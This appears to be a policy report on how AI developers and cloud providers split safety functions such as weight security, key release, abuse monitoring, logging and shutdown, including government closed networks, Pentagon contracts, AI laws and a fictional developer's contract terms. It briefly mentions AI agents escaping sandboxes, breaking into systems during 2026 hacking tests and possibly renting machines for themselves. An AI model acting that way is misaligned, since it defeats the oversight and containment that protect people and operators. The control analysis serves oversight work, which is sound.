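| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 8.8 hours a year | 8.8 hours a year |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 32 seconds a year | 53 minutes a year |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% | Almost never | 53 minutes a year |

Shared causes make the outage figures much worse. The second provider still removes most of the downtime, but the next three reduce it by almost nothing. The theft figures improve because several thefts that would have happened separately now happen together, and a thief needs only one copy. Five providers still carry three times the theft risk of one.

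The developer creates some of the shared causes itself. If its staff sign in to every provider through one identity system, as recommended in the section on weights, an intruder who takes over that system can reach every site, and a fault in it can lock the staff out everywhere. The developer should therefore keep a few emergency accounts that don't depend on the identity system, under strict two-person control.

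Adding providers can also increase the risk at each one. Engineers have to adapt the serving software, key checks and monitoring to every new cloud, and a security team that knows two systems well may not know five as thoroughly. If this raised the yearly chance of theft at each provider from 1% to 1.5%, the chance of a theft from at least one of five independent providers would be 7.3% a year.

A developer shouldn't treat an hour of downtime as comparable to the theft of its weights, because the theft is permanent. It can get much of the benefit of a spare provider by storing only encrypted weights there and withholding the key until it needs the site. If two providers run the model and three hold only encrypted copies, the risk to decrypted weights falls from 4.9% to about 2% a year. In return, the developer has to pay for idle chips or accept that the spare site may have none free in an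 emergency.

The safety functions are much easier to duplicate than the model service. The servers that issue permits, release keys, receive alerts and store logs need few chips and no copy of the weights, so a developer can place a second set with another provider without creating another site where the weights could be stolen. The duplicate logs contain customers' data and need the same protection as the originals. A developer that can afford only one kind of backup should duplicate the safety functions, even if its service to customers then goes down more often.

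### Would its own data centres free the developer?

Anthropic is moving partway towards its own data centres with Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the equipment and partners run the sites. Competitors such as Amazon and SpaceX would then not have the administrator access needed to read the machines' memory or copy their disks. Anthropic could also decide when to retire the machines, within the terms of its leases.

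Anthropic would still depend on the power grid and on chips made in Taiwan, mainly by TSMC. Anthropic's prospectus lists natural disasters, tension with China, trade restrictions and power failures among the threats, according to NDTV Profit. Local opposition could also delay new data centres.

A contractor's technician or a hostile firmware update might expose the weights on machines already in use, whereas a blockade of Taiwan would slow Anthropic's growth without exposing them. If Anthropic owned the building, it could choose the guards, install its own cameras and delay updates until its engineers had examined them, provided it hired enough people who can do this work.

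A developer could also become more vulnerable by moving from many rented sites to a few large ones of its own. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its remaining facilities might be unable to make up for the loss of a large one, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. If that large site also housed the key server and the alerts, the developer would have the same weakness that AWS's customers discovered in Virginia. A developer that owns its machines therefore has just as much reason to keep those functions somewhere else.

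## Can a developer keep its safeguards working inside a government's closed network?

A developer can guard against losing one cloud by running its key server and alerts in another, but it can't do this for a customer whose network has no outside connection. The US military has two such networks, SIPRNet for classified information and JWICS for top-secret material, according to International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*.

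The government has good reasons to cut these networks off. A prompt may name a target or an informant, and even an alert with no text attached could reveal that an operation is under way. But the developer needs the same information to spot misuse.

### What the developer loses

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department began using Claude Gov, versions of Claude made for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic supplied these models through partners' platforms, and the classified versions ran on AWS, according to Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs*.

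The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little Anthropic can do after delivering a model. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't access, alter or shut down the model. A monitor inside the system gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic's usage policy bans some uses, but only by contract.

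Updates are also slow. To change Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud provider and the department test before anyone uses it. Someone would also have to bring a separate classifier into the network and approve it. Anthropic built a classifier within two weeks after the Fable jailbreak. If a developer did the same and the network's operators then spent six weeks testing it (an invented figure), users could exploit the flaw for two months.

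Withdrawing a model can take even longer, including when the customer wants to stop using it. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but gave the department six months to phase it out. By 10 September, more than six months after the order, only about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

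A closed network makes some safety functions easier. An agent that escapes its sandbox there can't break into an outside company over the internet, and a thief can't send the weights out that way. The government provides both protections without the developer's help.

### What OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The table lists the agreement's main elements.

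| Element | Function it is meant to preserve | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment, with no copies on devices in the field | Control of the weights, and keeping the model out of weapons | Nothing without access to the network |
| Safety stack (classifiers and other safeguards) that OpenAI runs and updates | Abuse monitoring, and the power to restrict a capability | Only that OpenAI has claimed it in public |
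| Models that keep their safety training | Refusal of harmful requests | How the public versions behave, which may differ |
| Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance | Seeing how the department uses the model, and investigating problems | Nothing, since OpenAI gives neither their number nor their powers |
| Limits on use | Deciding what the model may do | The clauses OpenAI quotes, without the rest of the contract |
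| Right to terminate | Stopping the service | OpenAI's summary, which quotes no termination clause |

Running the model in a cloud does not by itself give the developer control, since Claude Gov ran in one and Anthropic could not monitor or stop it. OpenAI's advantage depends on its software and staff inside the network. If they can read alerts and change a classifier without asking the department, OpenAI has kept much more control than Anthropic did. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but it doesn't explain how an update gets into the network or who has to approve it.

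OpenAI also says that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected, so the other safeguards have to cover that case.

The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it might loosen this limit on its own. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The clause cites a directive dated January 2023, but it gives no date for the department policy it mentions.

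On 2 March, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data the government buys. It also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks it. The department's switch away from Claude suggests that termination would take months to have any effect. The government might also resist. Before the break with Anthropic, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without its restrictions.

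### Google and xAI

Google agreed in April to let the department use its Gemini models on classified work. The full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so the public knows it mainly through clauses that The Information reported. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes one of them, under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Under another, Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

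| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the safeguards | Anthropic, but only by supplying a new model that the department approves | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |
| What the developer can see | No prompts or risk scores | Whatever its cleared staff can see, which is not public | Not public |
| Limits on use | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, within the limits above | All lawful purposes, with a statement of what the system should not do |
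| Source | Court records | OpenAI's excerpts | Press reports of the contract |

Google formally kept the least control over its safeguards, but the difference from OpenAI could be smaller in practice, because a developer with full discretion may still agree to a large customer's requests.

Even less is known about xAI, the developer of Grok. Tom's Hardware lists it among the companies that have given the department broad classified access, and Vincent reports that Grok runs on Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir. Neither report says who operates Grok's safeguards.

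### Should a supplier have a veto?

The department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth answered that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. In March, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed it to exclude Claude from its contracts.

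The department has a strong argument about operations. Military commanders answer to elected officials, who answer to voters, and company executives don't. The company also knows less about the operation, and a refusal in the middle of a battle could get people killed. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that in December Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the department called for permission in real time. A commander under fire can't wait for that permission.

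The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in a second lawsuit, Anthropic accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The right to refuse a sale is much narrower than a veto over operations, but a supplier gains leverage when the customer has no alternative. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and the department now uses several.

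Michael had also warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed it had no such access, and argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with the next version. Judge Gregory Katsas took up this concern in the second case, saying everyone knew the department would need a new model within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

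The two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, the California court struck down one designation. It ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the law used for the designation covered sabotage by an adversary. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

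*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the appeals court also cited tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those cases. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its contracts.

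This ruling puts developers in a difficult position because the appeals court treated training as the risk, and training is the safeguard most likely to keep working after delivery. A developer can reduce the conflict by giving the customer a list of what the model will refuse and letting the customer test those refusals before relying on the model. That would only partly address the fear of hidden changes, since testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

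Most safety functions don't require a veto. The department has as much reason as any developer to stop thieves from copying the weights, to catch a spy using a colleague's login and to contain an agent that attacks the department's network. It could share alerts about these problems with a developer's cleared staff and still make every operational decision itself.

### What the critics say

Critics doubt that the published limits on military use would bind the government. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The reported clauses support his claim about the veto. The rest of the contract, which the public can't read, would partly determine whether a court treats "should not be used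 for" as binding.

Dario Amodei reportedly told Anthropic's staff in an internal memo that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". He runs a competitor that had just lost the department's business, and there is no public evidence that he had seen the safeguards in use. But OpenAI hasn't published evidence that they work.

OpenAI's account is weakest on what its staff can do. OpenAI says that cleared employees are "in the loop", but not that they can block a request or suspend a user. An engineer who sees a forbidden use might only be able to object. Secrecy rules could also stop the engineer from describing the problem to the executives who would have to decide whether to terminate the contract, if those executives lack the right clearance.

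Another gap is that clauses permitting all lawful use protect people only as far as the law does. If the law allows the government to buy location data and search it with AI, a lawful-use clause on its own allows it too. A specific ban can cover what the general clause misses, as OpenAI's March amendment does for this example, but someone still has to detect when the government violates it.

### Which functions survive

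A developer can build some protection into what it delivers. Refusals are trained into the model's weights, and a classifier can block requests without sending anything out of the network. But an operator that controls the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, and one that controls the serving software can turn the classifier off. Attestation could make the weights load only alongside an approved classifier, but the server that checks this would also have to be inside the closed network.

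In principle, a developer could also build in a way to stop the model. The expiring permits described earlier could last 90 days, and the developer could send each new one on a disk. But the developer could then disable the model by not sending the next permit, which is very close to what Michael feared, so a military customer would probably refuse this arrangement.

A developer can keep other functions only through its contract. These include limits on use, incident reports, prompt installation of new classifiers, withdrawal of a faulty model and deletion of the weights at the end. The work of OpenAI's cleared staff also belongs in this group, because the government grants their clearances and can revoke them. A developer should therefore negotiate deadlines, such as the number of days the operator has to install an urgent classifier, and name the person inside the network who must act.

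Without people or alerts inside the network, the developer can't see how the customer uses the model or link an attack there to one it has seen on another cloud. It also can't shut the model down if the operator objects. An inspector with security clearance who answers to neither the developer nor the unit using the model could restore some independent oversight, but only the government can grant that inspector access.

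The last decision the developer firmly controls is whether to deliver a model, and it faces that decision again with each new version. It should deliver a model only if it is willing to rely on the customer to catch misuse.

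## Which safety powers should the provider have, and what does the law require?

A developer that controls every safety function decides alone whether anybody else learns of a failure. The incidents of 2026 are a good argument against this arrangement, since OpenAI let a hacking test continue after an alert and Anthropic left the transcripts of Claude's break-ins unsearched for months. The developer may also be breaking the rules itself, for example by training a powerful model without telling the authorities.

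The compute provider is an obvious candidate to provide a second check, because it runs the machines and already keeps records of their use.

### Four jobs for the provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules for AI developers depend too heavily on what developers report about themselves. Compute providers could check those reports, much as banks verify their customers' identities and look into suspicious payments. The table lists the four jobs the paper proposes, along with its assessment of how practical each one was in 2024.

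| Job | What the provider would do | How practical in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the building, firmware and network | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who rents machines and how much they use | Highly practical, since providers already do it |
| Verifier | Check a tenant's identity, what kind of work it runs and how much computing it uses | Probably practical for large jobs, but not for details such as the training data |
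| Enforcer | Cut off an account or a particular model | Easy for an account, but impossible for one model without reading the tenant's code or data |

The proposal concerns companies that rent out machines. It leaves out services that sell access to finished models, such as Bedrock.

### What a provider can learn without reading anything

A provider knows how many chips a tenant rents and for how long, because it charges for them. It can use this to estimate how much computing the tenant has done:

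operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed used × time

Suppose a tenant rents 40,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If it uses 34% of their capacity, it performs about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues assumed the same percentage in a similar calculation. Illinois's new AI law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this tenant could have trained one.

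The calculation gives only an upper limit for any single job. At the same speed, the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, but Anthropic planned to use them mainly to answer subscribers' requests. To tell training from serving, the provider has to look at how the machines behave. In a big training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A service that answers customers' requests sends and receives internet traffic all day. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collected this kind of data to make their services run better.

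Classifiers trained on such data have distinguished AI jobs using ten different model designs with 95% accuracy, according to research that Heim and colleagues cite. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Real tenants would vary more, and some would disguise their work, although this usually makes a training run slower and more expensive.

These signals could reveal an unreported training run, but not what data the developer used, whether it tested the model or what people ask the model to do. A provider relying on them would have missed the hacktivist who used stolen keys, because those requests took up a tiny share of the computing.

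A tenant could also split a training run among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult, because a run ten times larger than the reporting threshold would need more than ten providers with enough chips. But developers now spread their work across providers for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic rents from at least six companies, and none of them can calculate its total computing use without information from the others.

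### Providers with a stake in the result

Some providers are too close to a developer to check it properly. Heim and colleagues warned that a provider with financial ties to a developer might help it file false reports, since both companies profit from fast progress. They suggested outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and rules to keep the two companies independent enough of each other. They also thought governments might have to license providers.

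A provider may also be too hostile to the developer. SpaceX owns a rival developer, and Musk said the company could take back its machines if Claude harmed humanity. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so it could have a reason to ignore violations or to be hostile. Inspections can catch a provider that ignores violations, but they come too late if a rival has already switched off the machines a developer uses. The better protection is to keep the provider from judging whether a model is harmful.

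### Hidden work and false alarms

A developer that uses confidential computing to protect its weights from the provider also hides what the model is doing. But the provider can still count the chips, measure their power use and see how much data they send. It mainly loses the ability to read the developer's code and data, which Heim and colleagues did not want it to have anyway.

A developer might also use the same hardware's attestation to prove that it had run a particular safety test without showing anyone its code. In 2024 nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use, and physical attacks published in 2025 showed that someone with access to a machine can forge its signed statements. A regulator that relied on attestation would therefore have to trust the provider not to help its tenant cheat.

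False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs a year, of which tenants have misdescribed ten (an invented number), and its classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the misdescribed jobs but also flag about 50 honest ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. That many false alarms would be tolerable if the provider responded by asking the tenant for an explanation, as a bank does about an odd payment, but far too many if it shut down the machines each time.

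### Pressure from governments

A government may like rented computing because access can be "restricted or shut off at any stage", as Egan and Heim (2023) write in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They were comparing it with exported chips, which nobody can take back.

If providers had to stop a tenant's models whenever an official asked, the government could use that power against a developer that had annoyed it. A California court found that the US government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. When officials wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, they had to send the order to Anthropic, so Anthropic knew about it and could object. If the order went to the provider instead, the developer might find out only when its service failed.

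Foreign developers would also have reason to worry about the provider's government. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when told to, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They recommend formal rules for when a provider must cut off a tenant, along with a way to appeal. An order should also be in writing, and the developer should normally see it before the provider acts.

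### When each company waits for the other

Having a second company watch for danger doesn't help if each company relies on the other to act. This happened with the internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked. Heim and colleagues describe the security work of providers and developers as complementary, but that doesn't settle which company should respond when both see the same warning.

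If AWS and Anthropic both received an alert about the same account, each might assume that the other was investigating. This danger increases with the number of functions they share. One company therefore has to be responsible for responding, and the other for checking that it has.

### Which powers the provider should have

These problems are a stronger argument against letting the provider stop a model than against letting it watch one. A provider should secure its buildings, hardware and network, because a tenant can't. It should keep records of who rented which machines and which outside addresses they contacted, and give these records to an investigator with legal authority even if the developer objects. It should also warn the developer promptly about a break-in or an attack coming from the developer's machines.

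The provider should be able to cut a network connection immediately when a tenant's machines are attacking someone. It can see the attack in its own traffic records, and it can restore the connection within minutes if it was wrong. But it should need the developer's agreement to switch off a whole cluster, except in a physical emergency or under a lawful order. If it only suspects that a model is dangerous, it should report its evidence to the developer and the authorities. On a managed platform, the provider also needs the power to suspend customers, because it holds their accounts.

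This division depends on an authority that can give such an order quickly. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that US law gave the government no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and that existing powers did not cover domestic developers. In June 2026, the government used export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, which suggests it still lacked a more suitable tool.

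### Legal duties on developers

The main AI laws place their safety duties on the developer and contain very little about whose machines it uses.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to dealing with rented computers. It requires developers (which it calls "providers") of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model "and the physical infrastructure of the model". This wording makes no exception for a building that somebody else owns. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must define which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders, and report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about it.

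California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights" against "internal or external parties", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same words, but its framework requirement starts in 2028.

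These laws require the framework to cover both insiders and outsiders, so it doesn't matter whether a cloud company's executives count as insiders, the point in dispute over Anthropic's old security policy. But the developer only has to describe its approach, and neither law sets a level of protection. The meaning of "unreleased" is also unclear. It could refer to weights that the developer hasn't published, which would cover every version of Claude, or to models that are not yet on sale, which would leave out the copies on Bedrock.

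New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely following those of New York and California, so New York's law probably treats rented machines in much the same way.

| Law | Who has the duty | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Closest it comes to rented machines |
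|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Protection of the model's physical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | 15 days | Protection of weights from "external parties" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | 72 hours | Probably similar to California and Illinois |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | 72 hours | The same words as California, and an audit that mentions contractors |

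The 72-hour deadlines come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's 15-day deadline comes from an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), as does the rule that a developer must report an imminent threat within 24 hours. Illinois has a similar 24-hour rule when lives are at risk.

These deadlines apply to fewer incidents than one might expect. In Illinois, theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". *California SB 53* (2025) uses the same definition. If thieves copied Claude's weights from a rented data hall and nobody got hurt, Anthropic would have to report the theft under the European code but probably not under either state's law. The break-ins during the 2026 hacking tests probably wouldn't count either, since they caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, the threshold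 in the laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

The timing is also a weakness when a developer rents its machines. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A provider's discovery of a break-in doesn't start the 72 hours, even if the provider then investigates privately for three weeks, and the act doesn't require the provider to tell the developer.

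Illinois places its duties on the "frontier developer", which it defines as whoever "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model". A developer that rents all its chips still initiates the training. AWS doesn't become responsible for Claude by selling it, although it could be responsible for Amazon's own models if they are large enough. Neither the Illinois act nor California's law has a clause that lets a developer pass a duty to a supplier. But they don't explicitly keep a developer responsible for work it outsources, as Europe's banking rules do for banks.

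Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, the auditor must examine the developer's internal controls, including who is responsible for ensuring that the developer, "its employees, and its contractors" carry them out. A compute provider is arguably a contractor, so an auditor could ask who oversees its work. The auditor must also receive all the material it reasonably needs, but the act doesn't specify how the auditor would obtain records that only AWS holds. Amazon and Google could not audit Anthropic, because the act excludes auditors with a financial interest in the developer.

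The penalties are small for companies of this size. An earlier text of the Illinois bill capped them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That text penalized developers that failed to follow their own frameworks, so a specific promise about rented machines would carry more legal risk than a vague one.

### Legal duties on providers

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on providers, but the bill did not become law. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed a way to promptly shut down both the training and every copy of the model under its control.

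The bill had separate duties for operators of large computing clusters. When a tenant used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the tenant, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and keep records. The operator would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down any machines the tenant was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. A year later, he signed SB 53, which has no duties for cluster operators.

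SB 1047 would have given providers little new power, because they can already switch off their machines. It would have required them to prepare to do so quickly and to know who their large customers were. It would also have ensured that both the developer and the provider could stop a model, which is useful if the developer refuses to or has lost control of its systems. But the bill did not specify when a provider should stop one.

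The federal government tried a narrower approach. In 2023, Egan and Heim pointed out that US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. They proposed a scheme modelled on banks' identity checks, limited to customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model. They also suggested that the checks could stop an AI agent from renting machines for itself, a scenario that seems less far-fetched after the break-ins of 2026.

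An executive order by President Biden in October 2023 adopted part of this idea. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require US cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers and report any that trained a very large model. The rule would have let the government restrict a foreign customer's access only in response to a pattern of malicious hacking. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the identity checks to domestic developers. Without that extension, the rule would not have covered Anthropic's or OpenAI's use of rented machines.

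President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Even a finished rule would have done little about misuse of models, because someone can use Claude through a stolen account to plan an attack without renting any chips.

Providers have general security duties that also protect AI developers. The EU's NIS2 Directive, for example, requires cloud and data centre companies to manage security risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. They must also tell their customers, where appropriate, about incidents likely to disrupt the service. But a thief can copy a model's weights without disrupting the service, so a provider could argue that this rule didn't require it to tell the developer.

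### What developers have promised

The developers' own safety frameworks could fill some of these gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found nine common elements. Eleven of the frameworks cover the security of model weights, and all twelve include measures against misuse. Eight set conditions for halting a model's development.

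None of the nine elements covers which functions a developer must keep in-house or may leave to a compute provider. One or two companies might have made such a promise, since the list includes only common elements, but it isn't standard practice. The omission matters most for promises to stop a model, because a developer can't do that alone on a managed platform.

Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all have frameworks on METR's list, and they or their parent companies also rent machines to other developers. METR treats them as developers, and the capability thresholds in their frameworks apply to their own models. Amazon's framework, for example, requires safeguards when "an Amazon frontier model" crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Under that wording, Claude could cross the same threshold while running on Amazon's machines without triggering the requirement.

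## What does a sound division look like on paper and in a drill?

Neither the law nor developers' published frameworks settle who does what on rented machines, so the companies have to write it down themselves. Harrow, a fictional developer with 300 employees, trains its model on a cluster leased from another company and serves its direct customers from the same machines. It also sells the model through one managed platform, which runs the model on its own computers and holds the accounts of customers who buy through it.

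### A first version of the table

In the table, "owner" means the company that owns the leased cluster, and "platform" means the company that runs the managed platform. "Each" means Harrow for its direct service and the platform for its own. An asterisk marks a cell that a reasonable person could fill in differently.

| Function | Answers for it | Decides | Operates | Sees | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
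| Access to the weights | Harrow | Harrow | Each | Each, with the platform's access records copied to Harrow* | Each |
| Keys to the weights | Harrow | Harrow | Harrow, on its own server* | Harrow | Harrow |
| Real-time classifiers | Harrow | Harrow | Each | Each | Each |
| Cross-request monitoring | Harrow | Harrow | Each* | Each, with alerts but no text sent to Harrow* | Each |
| Containment of Harrow's own agents | Harrow | Harrow | Harrow inside the cluster, owner at the outer connection | Harrow and owner | Harrow and owner |
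| Logs | Each company, for those it produces | Harrow | Harrow, owner and platform | Harrow, from copies | Each company, for those it produces |
| Account suspension | Each | Harrow for misuse of the model, platform for its other terms* | Each | Each | Each |
| Full stop | Harrow | Harrow | Harrow on the cluster, platform at Harrow's request | Each | Harrow, owner and platform* |

Harrow is responsible for most functions because it trained the model and chose where to run it. It also decides who may access the weights, because nobody can undo a theft. On the platform, it has to rely on access records that the platform produces about its own staff. Harrow could reasonably refuse to rely on those records and keep its most dangerous model on the leased cluster.

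Harrow runs its own key server so that neither provider can release a key by changing its own software. This cell is open to dispute because the platform may refuse to depend on an outside server, and a cloud company might run one more reliably than Harrow.

The classifiers have to run beside the model to block an answer in time, so whoever serves the model operates them. Harrow still sets the rules because it has tested what the model can do.

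Companies disagree most about cross-request monitoring. AWS reviews Bedrock customers' text itself, and OpenAI gets only a narrow safety signal from its own system. But Google Cloud's August 2026 instructions for Fable 5 required customers to turn on sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic in each location where they used the model.

When AWS still required sharing, Securosis objected that AWS had stopped being a neutral broker and become a "passthrough". Harrow's table follows AWS's approach to who reads the text, but Harrow also receives the alerts because an attacker might split the work between the platform and Harrow's direct service.

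For containment, Harrow writes the network rules because it knows what each test needs. The owner records traffic at the outer connection, beyond the agents' reach. Harrow decides what all three companies log because it will have to investigate any incident.

The company that holds an account can suspend it fastest, but Harrow should still decide what counts as misuse of its model. Sharing decisions about individual customers has a partial precedent at AWS, which decides whether a customer qualifies for zero data retention on a particular model "in coordination with the model provider".

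The owner appears in the last cell because it can always cut the power. Harrow's contract can only limit when it may do so.

### Turning the table into contract terms

Developers and cloud companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so the draft clauses below draw on standard terms, regulation and the few disclosed deals. The time limits are suggestions.

| Term | Draft clause | Could a smaller developer win it? |
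|---|---|---|
| Notice | The owner gives 180 days' written notice before ending the lease. It may cut off service sooner only in a physical emergency or under a lawful order, which it shows Harrow first if the law allows. | Probably not 180 days |
| Logs | Each provider delivers control-plane and network logs to storage Harrow chooses within five minutes, and warns Harrow when collection fails. | Standard logs, yes; records of the provider's own staff, unlikely |
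| Staff access | No provider employee may reach machines holding readable weights without Harrow's approval, a stated reason and a four-hour limit. | Only if the provider already sells this as a feature |
| Breach notification | Each provider tells Harrow within 24 hours of suspecting an intrusion that could reach its weights, keys or logs. | Perhaps, but for confirmed intrusions only |
| Audit | Harrow, or a firm it appoints, may inspect the controls once a year and after any breach. | Unlikely |
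| Emergency contacts | Each company keeps a duty officer reachable by phone at all hours. The platform withdraws a model version in every region within 15 minutes of a verified request. | The phone number, if it pays for support; the deadline, unlikely |
| Deletion at exit | Harrow may wipe the machines before it returns them. The provider destroys all remaining copies, including backups, within 30 days and certifies this in writing. | Deletion, yes; time to wipe the machines first, on a leased cluster |

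Harrow's 180 days would be twice the notice that Anthropic and SpaceX agreed. Many AI vendors' standard terms let the vendor end the contract whenever it likes, according to Solicitors Journal, which draws on research by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London. The journal suggests asking the vendor to try to overcome any disruption caused by new regulation and to restore the service quickly. Harrow is both a tenant and a vendor, so it should seek these promises from the owner and be ready to give them to its own customers.

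A promised end date offers little protection in an emergency. Google Cloud lists 8 June 2027 as Fable 5's earliest possible retirement date, but the export-control order took the model offline within days of its release. Harrow therefore needs separate clauses for planned retirement and sudden withdrawal.

The staff-access clause relies on technical and procedural controls as well as the contract. Hurel and colleagues divide controls on outside evaluators into technical, procedural and contractual, and recommend giving evaluators only the access a task needs, for a limited time. The same approach works for a provider's administrators. The contract forbids unapproved access, an approval system enforces the four-hour limit, and the key server does not release keys to altered software. A dishonest administrator may ignore the contract but still has to get past the approval system and the key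 server.

Harrow's breach clause requires a provider to report within 24 hours of suspecting a break-in, because confirming one might take weeks. European cloud companies already owe the authorities an early warning within the same period. If a provider objects that it would have to report many false alarms, Harrow can agree to keep early warnings confidential and not to treat them as admissions of fault.

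The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, offers a model for the audit clause. When a supplier supports a bank's critical functions, DORA requires the contract to give the bank, or a firm it appoints, unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The contract must also provide a transition period when the bank leaves the supplier. An AI developer has no such legal backing, so it must negotiate these terms.

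A developer without an audit right can follow the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, which recommend that customers get the provider's audit report or certification, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise them with the provider. For example, a report might cover the provider's ordinary servers but leave out the AI chips that hold the weights.

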